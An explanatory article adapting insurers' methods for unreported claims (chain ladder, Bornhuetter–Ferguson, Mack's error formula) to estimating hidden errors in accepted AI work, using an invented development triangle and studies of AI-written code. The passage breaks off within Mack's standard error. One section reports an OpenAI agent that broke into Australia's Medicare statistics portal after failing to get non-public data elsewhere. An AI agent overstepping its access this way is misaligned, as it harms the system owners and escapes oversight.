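# Estimating undiscovered AI errors with insurers' methods for unreported claims

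## Claims that have happened but are not yet reported, and their counterpart in AI work

Insurers call a claim "incurred but not reported" (IBNR) when the event behind it has happened but nobody has told them about it yet. Any company that insures cars, buildings or legal liability has such claims when it closes its accounts, and it must set money aside for them without knowing how many there are. Actuaries estimate the amount from how long earlier claims took to come in.

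Work that people hand to AI systems raises a similar problem. An AI agent writes code or reconciles a ledger, someone checks and accepts the result, and weeks or months later someone else finds a mistake. At any time, the accepted work contains errors that nobody has found, so the list of known errors is too short by an unknown amount. Actuaries have two standard methods for estimating this kind of gap, the chain ladder and the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method. Applying them to AI errors is a proposal rather than an established practice, and how useful they are depends on how closely the two problems match.

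### One accident, three dates

Suppose a delivery van knocks down a cyclist on 12 November 2025. She goes home sore, learns in February that she cracked a vertebra, and her lawyer writes to the van owner's insurer on 3 March 2026. A claims handler opens a file with an estimate of $8,000. The injury heals badly, the cyclist needs an operation, and the insurer settles for $30,000 in August 2027. The claim has an accident date, a report date and a settlement date. Actuaries group it under "accident year" 2025, even though it was reported and settled later, because the policy in force on the day of the accident covers it.

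At the end of 2025 the insurer already owes the cyclist $30,000, but its files contain nothing about her. That $30,000 is IBNR in the strict sense. At the end of 2026 the file exists but still shows only $8,000, and the missing $22,000 is future growth on a known claim. Some actuaries call this second part IBNER, for "incurred but not enough reported".

Insurers have not always reserved for both unreported claims and growth on known claims. In *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972), Bornhuetter and Ferguson complained that many companies provided only for unreported claims, and saw "no rational basis for this practice". They argued that "incurred but not reported" need not refer only to unreported claims, and that a shortfall that will emerge on a known claim is as much a debt from a past accident as an unreported claim is. They also wanted the reserve to allow for known claims that turn out cheaper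 than expected. Separating the two parts is unnecessary when the only question is how much to set aside, but it helps in running the company, because growth on known claims shows a manager how good the claims department's first estimates are.

How long this takes depends on the kind of insurance. For property insurers in 1972, IBNR was mostly November and December losses that were not yet on the books at year's end, and most were recorded within three months. Liability insurance is slower. Blanchard and Hosford (2023), in *Liabilities for General Insurance*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook on risk, note that claims on some policies arrive decades after the policy has expired. They add that for non-life insurers, what they owe for past events is commonly the largest liability on the balance sheet, and estimating it is frequently the largest threat to solvency.

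### A formula from 1934

Thomas Tarbell published a formula for the strict kind of IBNR in 1934, in the proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society. As Bornhuetter and Ferguson set it out, the insurer takes last year's IBNR, which it can now observe because the late claims have come in, and scales it by the growth in recent claims:

IBNR this year = IBNR last year × (N × C for October–December this year) ÷ (N × C for October–December last year)

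N is the number of claim notices and C is the average cost per notice. If last year's late claims came to $1 million, and the final quarter's claims cost 20% more in total than a year earlier, the reserve is $1.2 million.

By 1972 many insurers were still doing much the same, usually with premiums in place of the final quarter's claims. Bornhuetter and Ferguson wrote that anyone who surveyed current practice and then reread Tarbell might conclude that it was still 1934. They meant this as a compliment to Tarbell and "a serious indictment against the actuarial profession". New York's insurance statute, as they quoted it, already required every insurer to hold reserves for all losses incurred, "whether reported or unreported", so insurers had to estimate the unreported ones.

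They accepted Tarbell's approach for property insurance, where almost nothing new emerges after 24 months. For business where claims emerge more slowly, they gave an example of how badly it can fail. An insurer has $10 million of premiums in force in 1969 and observes $1 million of IBNR, or 10% of premiums. In 1970 it has $13 million of premiums and observes $1.5 million of IBNR, or 11.54%. Premiums reach $16.9 million in 1971, and the formula gives a reserve of $1.95 million.

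But 10% of the 1970 premiums would have been $1.3 million, so $200,000 of that year's figure was a surprise. Suppose the surprise came from old accidents, whose cost grew more than usual between the third and fourth annual review. Accidents from the following year will go through the same stage during 1971. At the end of 1971, three later accident years will not have reached it, and each is 30% larger than the one before. They add about $338,000, $439,000 and $571,000 to the ordinary 10% of 1971 premiums, which is $1.69 million. The right reserve is therefore about $3.04 million, more than 50% higher than the formula's figure.

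The same arithmetic applies to AI work. If a team discovers that its coding agent made a kind of mistake months ago that takes a long time to surface, the agent has probably made the same kind of mistake every month since. If the team has also delegated more work each month, most of those mistakes are in the recent work.

### Translating the terms

| Insurance | AI work |
|---|---|
| Accident | A faulty output that somebody accepts |
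| Report of the claim | Discovery of the error |
| Reporting delay | Discovery delay: the time from acceptance of the work to discovery of the error |
| Accident year | Cohort: all the work accepted in one period |
| Premium | Exposure: the amount of work that could have gone wrong, such as the number of tasks delegated |
| Unreported claim (IBNR) | Hidden error: an error already present in accepted work that nobody has found yet |
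| Growth in a known claim | A known error that turns out to cost more than people first thought |
| Settlement | Repair |

Time is measured from acceptance, so a mistake that a reviewer catches beforehand is not counted. A team that only counts its errors can mostly ignore the part of IBNR that comes from known errors turning out worse than first thought. That part matters once the team wants to know what its errors will cost, because a bug that seemed to affect one invoice in March may turn out in May to have corrupted a year of them.

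Premium translates less well to AI work. It measures volume but also partly reflects risk, because an underwriter charges a haulage firm more than a commuter. A count of delegated tasks measures only volume, since ten thousand tasks might be spelling corrections or database migrations. Bornhuetter and Ferguson allowed some freedom in choosing the base, as long as it moves with the exposure to unreported claims. A raw task count does that only while the mix of tasks stays the same.

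They also passed on a warning that a fast-growing insurer has more policies in force at the end of the year than at the start, so accidents bunch towards the end and a larger share of them is unreported when the books close. A firm that doubles its use of AI agents every few months has this problem much more severely than any insurer did in 1972, and would do better to group its work by month or week than by year.

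The analogy between insurance claims and AI errors is probably weakest at the reporting step. An injured cyclist wants compensation and has a lawyer to help her get it, but a wrong figure in an accepted spreadsheet has no claimant. Somebody has to come across the error, and some errors will never be found.

### Three months in Australia

The dates of one 2026 AI incident are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was working on a question about medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved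 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message the following afternoon. The incident became public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notification and promised that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

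The length of the delay depends on which event marks its end. OpenAI's own record came at most 54 days after the breach, the email 83 days after it and the public announcement 97 days after it. Discovery delay, as defined above, ends at the first of these, when somebody established that the breach had happened. The further 29 days before the email measure how promptly a company tells the people affected, which matters a great deal but is a different quantity. If a team logs some errors by the date its own staff found them and others by the date a customer complained, the resulting pattern of delays will not be accurate for either measure.

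The case is a slightly unusual example of an error in accepted work, because the fault lay in how the agent went about the task, and its answer about medical spending may have been fine. But it shows how hidden errors from a single cohort come to light over time. In early September the public knew of no June breach at an Australian government site. By 24 September it knew of the Medicare breach. In early October, according to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also got into a New South Wales government website in June. The known record for June kept getting worse through the autumn, although the events of June had not changed.

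By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, was going back through its records "month by month" and expected to notify more. The search covered 50 petabytes of data and cost over $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). An insurer in that position would have to estimate how many notifications were still to come.

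### Why the newest work looks best

Suppose a firm accepts 1,000 AI tasks every month, and each month's work contains 50 errors. The firm finds 20 of the 50 by the end of the first month, 30 by the end of the second, 36 by the end of the third and 40 by the end of the fourth. At the end of April, its log shows 40 errors for January, 36 for February, 30 for March and 20 for April. The error rate seems to have halved from 4% to 2%, but it was actually 5% every month.

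The observed error rate for a cohort is its true rate multiplied by F(a), the share of the cohort's errors that people have found by age a. F rises with age, so the youngest cohort always has the smallest F, and the error rate appears to fall steadily even when the true rate is constant. This bias makes the newest cohorts look better than they are, and those usually include work by the latest model, which managers most want to judge.

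Published research on AI-written code may contain an example. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 2,275 merged ones by humans, all from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They divided the time between each project's first and most recent agent pull requests into four equal "quarters". To find bugs, they searched for later commits (saved code changes) whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and used a standard algorithm to trace each repair back to the change that introduced the problem.

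The share of agent pull requests that introduced a bug fell over the four quarters. Only the drop from the second to the third was statistically significant, and the effect was small. The paper's possible explanations include reviewers growing familiar with AI code and the agents improving.

A third possibility is that the later bugs had not surfaced yet. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues mention no equal follow-up period for the four quarters when they describe their method and its weaknesses, and they stopped collecting pull requests on 20 November 2025. Within any project, bugs in first-quarter work had more time to surface than bugs in last-quarter work. OpenAI's Codex, which wrote almost two-thirds of the agent pull requests they collected, came out only in May 2025, so a Codex project's quarters last about seven weeks at most, and some of the final quarter's code may have been days old. Reading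 the projects' repair history at a later date would have reduced this imbalance but not removed it, because every quarter would have gained the same extra time.

The shape of the decline does not quite fit this explanation, though. In the invented log above, the monthly drops are 4, 6 and 10 errors, because the bias is largest for the most recent work. If waiting time were the only cause, the steepest fall should come between the third and fourth quarters, but the study found almost no change there (a p-value of 0.69). So some of the improvement may be real.

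The data are too rough to settle it. There are only about 570 agent pull requests per quarter on average. An earlier evaluation put the tracing tool's precision at 0.39 and its recall at 0.67, meaning that about six in ten of the changes it flagged had caused no bug and that it missed a third of those that had. False alarms also accumulate over time, because each later "fix" is another chance for the tool to wrongly flag an old change.

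The comparison between agents and humans is more reliable. The human pull requests came from the same projects and quarters, so their bugs had about as much time to be found. Agents did slightly better in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth, and even then it was negligible. The comparison still assumes that bugs in AI code and human code are found equally quickly. If maintainers check agents' code more closely, they will find its bugs sooner, and a sample of recent pull requests will make agents look worse than they are.

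A researcher can remove most of the bias by giving every pull request the same window, say the first 60 days after merging, and dropping any that are younger. But this excludes the newest work, which people most want to know about, and every bug that takes longer than 60 days to appear. Actuaries instead keep the young cohorts. They estimate F from older cohorts, whose errors have had time to appear, and use it to correct the recent counts.

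## Turning an error log into a development triangle

To estimate how many hidden errors remain in a recent cohort, a team needs to know how quickly errors in earlier cohorts were found. An ordinary bug list rarely contains that information, because it usually records when somebody reported each problem and whether it is still open, but not when the team accepted the faulty work. Without that acceptance date, nobody can assign the error to a cohort or say how long it stayed hidden.

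### What the log needs

A team must first decide what counts as one error. Five customers may complain about the same wrong invoice, and one misunderstanding by an agent may cause errors in forty invoices. The example below counts at most one error per task, so the five complaints count as one error and the forty wrong invoices count as forty. Other rules would work too, as long as the team applies the same one throughout. If it starts logging small formatting slips in July, the recorded error rate will rise that month even if the agent performs no worse.

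Each error then needs two dates. The acceptance date is the day somebody merged the code or signed off the report. The discovery date is the day somebody established that the work was wrong and, as the Medicare case showed, not the day the people affected heard about it. The repair date can't replace the discovery date, because a team may know about a bug for months before fixing it.

The log should also name who or what found the error, whether a customer, a colleague who reused the work, a scheduled audit or an automated scanner. Some of these find errors much sooner than others. If the firm buys a new scanner in October, that month's count will include errors from every cohort that would otherwise have surfaced later. A team that has recorded the finder can see this and redo the count without the scanner's finds.

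For each cohort, the team also needs the exposure, which here is the number of tasks it accepted, including those nobody has complained about. An error log contains only failures, so this number has to come from another source, usually the system that assigns the work. It is worth storing the model and the type of task at the same time, because this takes almost no effort on the day of acceptance and reconstructing them a year later may be impossible.

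### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm delegates work to AI agents for one calendar year and groups it by quarter. It accepts 1,000 tasks from January to March (cohort A), 1,500 from April to June (B), 2,250 from July to September (C) and 3,400 from October to December (D). Three entries from its log look like this:

| Accepted | Discovered | Found by | Cohort | Age at discovery |
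|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 30 March | Customer | A | 1 |
| 30 March | 2 April | Automated test | A | 2 |
| 14 May | 20 November | Auditor | B | 3 |

Age counts calendar quarters, and the quarter of acceptance is age 1. This measure is coarse, since the customer's error, hidden for 87 days, is recorded at age 1, while the error the automated test found in three days is recorded at age 2. With dozens of errors in each group, the unevenness mostly averages out if the work is spread over each quarter in roughly the same way. Grouping by month would be more precise, but each group would contain fewer errors and the counts would vary more.

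Sorting the whole log by cohort and age, and adding up as the ages go on, gives the development triangle:

| Cohort | Tasks accepted | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Jan–Mar) | 1,000 | 40 | 72 | 90 | 100 |
| B (Apr–Jun) | 1,500 | 62 | 104 | 134 | |
| C (Jul–Sep) | 2,250 | 88 | 156 | | |
| D (Oct–Dec) | 3,400 | 130 | | | |

Each row follows one cohort over time. The firm knew of 40 errors in cohort A at the end of March, 72 at the end of June, 90 at the end of September and 100 at the end of December.

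Each column shows the cohorts at the same age. At age 1 the firm had found errors in 4.0% of A's tasks, 4.1% of B's, 3.9% of C's and 3.8% of D's. At age 2 the rates are 7.2% for A, 6.9% for B and 6.9% for C, and at age 3 they are 9.0% for A and 8.9% for B. The firm found errors at about the same rate in December's tasks as in January's, so the agents may have been making them about as often.

Each diagonal from bottom left to top right contains everything the firm knew on one date. The last diagonal (130, 156, 134 and 100) adds up to 520 known errors at the end of December. The one before it (88, 104 and 90) adds up to 282 at the end of September, so the firm found 238 errors in the final quarter. Dividing the December figures by the number of tasks gives 10.0% for A, 8.9% for B, 6.9% for C and 3.8% for D, which is the same false improvement as in the monthly log.

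The empty cells at the lower right represent errors that the firm will find later. A team that has both dates for every error can rebuild any earlier diagonal. If it keeps only a running total for each cohort, it has just the latest diagonal, unless someone saved the old reports.

### Finding the commit that caused a bug

The invented firm knows which task each error came from, but software teams often don't know which commit introduced a bug. When someone notices a crash and fixes it, the commit shows the date of the fix but not the date of the mistake.

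The standard way to look for the earlier commit is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It takes the lines that the repair deleted and looks up which commit last changed each of them. This only works if the deleted lines caused the bug. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails to check its input. The repair may only add a check, leaving no deleted lines to trace.

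They measured accuracy on Linux kernel bugs for which developers had named the responsible commit. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The 2005 algorithm scored 0.54, and after two decades of refinements the best method of 2025 scored 0.64. An AI agent that searched the history of the repaired files for short text patterns scored 0.81.

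Some causes lie outside those files. A developer may rename a function and forget to update a call to it somewhere else. The repair then changes the call, and the history of that line doesn't lead back to the renaming. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that for more than 13% of bug-introducing commits in the Linux kernel, the repair touched entirely different files. The researchers let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search a project's whole history freely. It scored 0.771 on 79 Java bugs, and 0.938 after they corrected mistakes in the answer key. The higher score is probably a little too high, because they found those mistakes while examining the agent's failures. Developers had also already written down the cause of all 79 bugs, and bugs without such a record may well be harder to trace.

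SZZ's mistakes probably tend to date errors too late, which puts them in the wrong row of the triangle. Suppose an agent introduces a bug in February, somebody reformats the line in August, and a user finds the bug in September. Plain SZZ blames the August commit, though several later versions try to filter out cosmetic changes. The bug is then counted in cohort C at age 1 instead of cohort A at age 3. Enough cases like this would make discovery look faster than it is, and any estimate of hidden errors would be too low. Bugs whose fixes delete no lines are missing from the triangle altogether.

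An easier approach skips tracing and counts any repair that follows soon after. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, shows that this count can be a poor measure of defects. It checked whether developers who merged a pull request opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days. The base rate was 45.5%, and the rate for AI-labelled work was 5.3 percentage points higher. But developers who merged AI-labelled work were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which is unrelated to defects. They were busier in general, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points was well within chance.

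Linux kernel developers avoid most of this work by adding a "Fixes:" line to a repair, which names the commit that introduced the bug. They have done this since October 2013, and other researchers have collected 76,046 such pairs of commits. A firm that delegates work to AI agents could ask whoever repairs an error to record the number of the task that caused it. That person has usually just worked out where the error came from, and entering the number takes a few seconds.

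### Working out whether an AI wrote it

With public code, a researcher also has to establish that the faulty commit was AI work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of trace. Some agents commit from their own account, some leave a standard phrase in the commit message, and some add a tag to the developer's name. Others leave only a configuration file in the project, which suggests that somebody uses the tool but doesn't show which commits it wrote.

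The number of AI commits a researcher finds depends heavily on which traces they look for. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude Code's own account. When they also searched for message signatures, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many, and even that is a lower bound. They found configuration files for the coding tool Cursor in 28,909 projects but could not identify any of its commits. A separate dataset contained 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, yet Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to it. Many projects "squash" a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's name.

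*LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of vulnerable AI-written functions, uses up to 47 text patterns, such as "generated with ChatGPT", to identify AI code. The patterns matched 7,018 of 321,000 commits, or 2.2%. *LLMVul* notes that another group found about 2%. If both groups looked for the same sort of trace, their agreement is little help in estimating how much AI code carries no trace.

Missing traces distort an error rate less than a count. If a researcher uses the same traces to identify faulty AI commits and all AI commits, both numbers are too low by a similar factor, so the rate may still be about right. The rate becomes unreliable when the two numbers come from different sources, as when someone divides traceable vulnerabilities by a company's own statement of how much of its code AI writes.

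Exposure data can also arrive late. Khosravani and Mockus found that both AI and human commits fell by about half in April 2026, the last month of their data, and attributed the drop to an index that was still being filled. An exposure count that is too small makes the newest cohort's error rate look too high, while discovery delay makes it look too low, and the two biases would cancel only by chance. A firm that counts its own tasks at acceptance avoids both the missing traces and the lagging index.

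### Vulnerabilities by month of disclosure

Researchers often track merged AI code for a fixed window. *Will It Survive?* (2026) summarises earlier work, in which the windows run from three to 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. In a triangle, this 30-day result is a single column with all the cohorts added together.

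Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab counts vulnerabilities linked to AI tools by date of disclosure. For its Vibe Security Radar, which covers May 2025 onward, the lab collects public security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability, and traces the history back to the commit that introduced it. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the repository to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the vulnerability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the radar linked 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and 35 in March.

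The March figure of 35 cases covers only part of the month. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives a total of 74 cases, about 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first quarter of 2026. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates that total to 20 March, so the 35 cases had probably accumulated in less than three weeks. The dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, reached 78 cases with coverage to 24 March. It still showed the same total and end date when Panorama's *Vibe Coding* described it some time after mid-July.

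All these counts are too low, for two unrelated reasons. One is that AI traces are often missing. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number is probably five to ten times what his team detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 security advisories. The team can confirm only about 20 cases there because the project's developers have removed most of the AI signatures. Tracing also has to start from a fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the lab scanned came with one. These vulnerabilities are all public already, but they have not been linked to an AI tool, and waiting longer will not supply that link.

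The other reason is delay. AI-written code merged by March 2026 must contain vulnerabilities that were still undiscovered or unpublished. Zhao's multiplier does not cover them, because he derives it from existing advisories. The two shortfalls multiply. If the radar recognises one in five disclosed cases, and people have so far disclosed half of the eventual total, the radar contains one in ten of that total. Correcting for the missing signatures would still leave half of the total uncounted.

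A triangle still works if attribution misses a constant share of AI errors, because every cell in a row falls by the same proportion and the development factors (the growth from one age to the next) don't change. But the share may not be constant. Zhao notes that Claude Code always leaves a signature while some of GitHub Copilot's suggestions leave none, so the share the radar can recognise changes with each tool's popularity.

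The rise from 6 to 15 to 35 also cannot show that AI code is getting worse. A count by month of disclosure adds up one diagonal of the triangle, which includes discoveries from every cohort so far. Counted this way, the invented firm's errors rose almost sixfold over the four quarters, from 40 to 94, 148 and then 238, although its error rate hardly changed. The firm delegated more work each quarter, and each quarter also brought late discoveries from more earlier cohorts. The amount of AI code was certainly growing while the radar's count rose. In the projects where Khosravani and Mockus found AI commits, the AI share of all commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

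The lab's tracing step identifies the commit that introduced each error, which should also make it possible to sort the cases by month of introduction. But 11 months of coverage make a triangle of 66 cells, so the 78 cases would average about one per cell, too few to reveal a pattern of delay.

### Issues that remain in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger dataset that includes ages. It covers about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants, identified by explicit traces of the tools. The commits come from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

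For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis tools, which flag suspicious patterns without running the code, on the files before and after the change. They counted a warning as an AI-introduced issue if it appeared only after the change and on a line the commit had altered. This gave 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were "code smells" (patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain), 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were genuine.

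They then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues that they could track, 105,364 were, or 22.7%. By age, the results were:

| Time since the AI commit | Commits | Issues tracked | Still present | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
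| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

Discovery delay does not affect the number of issues per commit, because Liu and colleagues ran the same tools on every commit, whatever its age. The newest commits average 1.64 issues and the oldest 1.22, whereas in an ordinary error log the newest work would look cleanest. If a tool can detect a kind of mistake, a team does better to run it on all its work than to estimate how many such mistakes remain. The triangle is for errors that turn up only when somebody uses the work.

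The survival rates are harder to use because Liu and colleagues looked at each project only once, in its latest version. Each age group therefore appears at a single age, and the table is one diagonal of a triangle. It has no row that follows a group over time, so it doesn't show what share of the oldest group's issues had already gone after three months.

Survival rises, falls and rises again with age. If all the groups had behaved the same way, it would fall steadily, since older issues have had more chances to disappear. The groups probably differ in something besides age, such as the mix of projects or tools. A few huge commits may also affect the pattern, because commits with any issues had 17.5 on average, and deleting one badly generated folder could remove hundreds at once.

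The researchers' check gives some support for this last explanation. The accuracy figures they report for the 99 issues imply that their software marked 45 of them as surviving, twice the share in the full data. They drew these issues from a small set of commits that they verified individually, where giant commits probably carried less weight. If so, issues from a typical commit survive much more often than 22.7% of the time.

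Removal is also a different event from discovery. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, an AI commit used a variable that did not exist, which made the program fail. A maintainer corrected it after 42 days, so somebody evidently discovered the error within that time. In Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after an AI commit added it, as part of routine tidying of linting errors. A web request without a time limit, which an agent added to another project in December 2024, is still there. The maintainers may never have noticed it, or they may know about it and not mind. Liu and colleagues also count an issue as resolved when someone deletes the whole file, even though that person may never have seen the problem.

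Some of the missing diagonals can be recovered because Git, which stores these projects' histories, keeps old versions. Anyone with enough computing time could repeat the survival check on each project as it stood three, six and nine months after each commit. That would produce a proper triangle of removals. A triangle of discoveries would require the date a maintainer first noticed each issue, which commit histories often omit.

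## The chain-ladder method: projecting from past discovery patterns

The chain-ladder method fills in the empty corner of a development triangle by assuming that error counts for newer cohorts will grow as they did for older ones. In the invented firm, cohort A's known errors rose from 40 to 72 between its first and second quarters, and B's and C's grew by similar ratios. Cohort D has 130 known errors after one quarter, so the firm expects that count to grow by about the same ratio in its second quarter.

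The reinsurance actuary Thomas Mack called the chain-ladder method probably the most popular way to estimate IBNR claims, because it is simple and seems to need almost no assumptions. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) showed that the method does need some assumptions and derived a formula for how far off its estimates are likely to be.

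### Filling in the triangle

Write C(i, k) for the number of errors found in cohort i by age k, and n for the number of cohorts. The calculation goes like this:

1. For each age k, take the cohorts old enough to have reached age k + 1. Add up their counts at age k + 1 and divide by the sum of the same cohorts' counts at age k. The result is the development factor f(k).
2. Multiply each cohort's latest count by the factors for all the ages it still has to go through. This gives its ultimate.
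3. Subtract the latest count. What remains is the estimate of hidden errors.

In symbols, the development factor is

f(k) = [C(1, k+1) + … + C(n−k, k+1)] ÷ [C(1, k) + … + C(n−k, k)]

and for the invented firm this gives:

- f(1) = (72 + 104 + 156) ÷ (40 + 62 + 88) = 332 ÷ 190 = 1.747
- f(2) = (90 + 134) ÷ (72 + 104) = 224 ÷ 176 = 1.273
- f(3) = 100 ÷ 90 = 1.111

Cohort C's 156 errors count towards f(1) but not f(2), because nobody knows yet how many C will have at age 3. Cohort D contributes to none of the factors. Its ultimate is 130 × 1.747 × 1.273 × 1.111, or about 321. The completed triangle has the projections in italics:

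| Cohort | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 72 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 62 | 104 | 134 | *149* | 15 |
| C | 88 | 156 | *199* | *221* | 65 |
| D | 130 | *227* | *289* | *321* | 191 |

The firm knows of 520 errors and should expect about 271 more, so roughly a third of the errors in the year's work are still undiscovered.

The factors also give F(a), the share of errors found by age a. It is 1 divided by the product of the remaining factors, or 40% at age 1, 71% at age 2 and 90% at age 3. It is 100% at age 4 only because the triangle stops there. If some errors in cohort A are still undiscovered, the firm also needs a tail factor.

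Dividing by these shares removes most of the false improvement in the December log, where the error rate fell from 10.0% for cohort A to 3.8% for cohort D. The corrected rates for cohorts A to D are 10.0%, 9.9%, 9.8% and 9.4%.

Much of the estimate depends on very few counts. Cohort D accounts for 191 of the 271 estimated hidden errors, and its estimate starts from a single count. If the firm had found ten more errors in D by the end of December, the estimate of D's hidden errors would rise by about 15. The last factor comes from cohort A alone, and every later cohort uses it. Four more errors in A's final quarter would add about 28 to the total. Insurers have the same problem. In *Outstanding Claims Reserves*, a study note for trainee actuaries, Hardy (2022) works through an example with ten accident years and points out that the newest year supplies over 60% of the estimate, based on one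 observation.

### Mack's three assumptions

Mack worked backwards from the chain-ladder arithmetic and found three conditions that the claims would have to meet for it to be the right calculation.

**Expected growth is proportional to the current count.** In symbols, E[C(i, k+1) | C(i, 1), …, C(i, k)] = f(k) × C(i, k). The left side is the expected count at the next age, given the cohort's counts so far. The factor f(k) is the same for every cohort, and only the latest count affects the result. At the same age, a cohort that went from 88 errors to 156 has the same expected next count as one that went from 150 to 156.

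Mack's *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) advises against using the method where unusually fast growth in one period tends to precede slow growth in the next. That could easily happen with AI errors. If a client audits all of one cohort's work in its second quarter, it will find errors that would otherwise have surfaced in the third, and the chain ladder will still multiply the inflated count by the usual growth factor.

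Mack's own example, a triangle of liability claims covered by reinsurers, shows another way the assumption of proportional growth can fail. One accident year had only $106,000 of claims at the end of its first year and $4.3 million a year later, 40 times as much. Another grew from $5 million to $8.3 million, a factor of 1.65. A small first figure probably reflected slow reporting that year much more than low total claims. Mack judged that the pooled factor would probably give forecasts that were too low for years that began below $2 million and too high for years that began above $4 million.

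The chain-ladder method assumes that cohorts are independent of each other, so the firm can't predict whether cohort B will turn out worse than expected from the fact that cohort A did. A calendar-period effect, such as a new audit tool that finds errors in every cohort at once, breaks this assumption.

**The variance is proportional to the current count.** In symbols, Var[C(i, k+1) | C(i, 1), …, C(i, k)] = σ²(k) × C(i, k), where σ²(k) is an unknown constant for each age. Mack inferred this from how the method averages growth ratios. From age 1 to age 2, the older cohorts have these ratios: 1.80 for A, 1.68 for B and 1.77 for C. The chain-ladder factor weights each ratio by its age-1 count, so C's ratio, based on 88 errors, counts more than twice as much as A's, based on 40. This weighting gives the most precise average only if a ratio's variance is inversely proportional to the count behind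 it. A plain average would suit a different assumption about the variance. Here it gives 1.750 instead of 1.747, which changes D's estimate by less than one error.

Proportional growth and independence are enough to make the estimated factors unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the same process produced many triangles. Suppose we know the age-1 counts but not the age-2 counts. Each cohort's expected age-2 count is f(1) times its age-1 count, so the expected sum of the age-2 counts is f(1) times the sum of the age-1 counts. Dividing the age-2 sum by the age-1 sum therefore gives f(1) on average, whatever the age-1 counts are.

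The ultimate uses a product of several estimated factors, and that product is unbiased too. This is not automatic, because the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages, and the factors share data. The 72 and 104 errors at age 2 are in the numerator of f(1) and also make up the denominator of f(2). The estimated factors are still uncorrelated, which Mack called surprising. Once the age-2 counts are known, the estimate of f(1) is fixed, and the estimate of f(2) averages out to the true f(2) whether the estimate of f(1) was high or low.

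A firm can check some of this against its own data. Mack suggested plotting each cohort's next count against its current one, where there are about six points or more, to see whether the points lie along a straight line through zero. The invented triangle has at most three. Twelve monthly cohorts would give eleven points for the first factor and six for the sixth, but the counts in each cell would be smaller. The checks would still be weak. Hardy tested her ten-year triangle for correlation between successive factors. She found a significant correlation at one of six steps with one standard test and none with a test based on ranks, and noted that tests on such small samples have little power.

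### How large the error is likely to be

Mack's main result is a standard error that needs only the triangle itself. For a single cohort, the squared standard error is

U² × the sum, over the remaining ages k, of [σ²(k) ÷ f(k)²] × [1 ÷ C(i, k) + 1 ÷ S(k)]

U is the cohort's estimated ultimate. C(i, k) is its count at age k, known or projected. S(k) is the denominator the firm used to calculate f(k), and it equals 190, 176 and 90 for the three steps.

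The two fractions in the last bracket represent two sources of error. The term 1 ÷ C(i, k) covers chance in the outcome, since cohort D would not grow by exactly the true factors even if the firm knew them. This random variation is larger, relative to expected growth, for small counts than for large ones. The term 1 ÷ S(k) covers error in the factors, which the firm has estimated from a few older cohorts. More history reduces only the second error.

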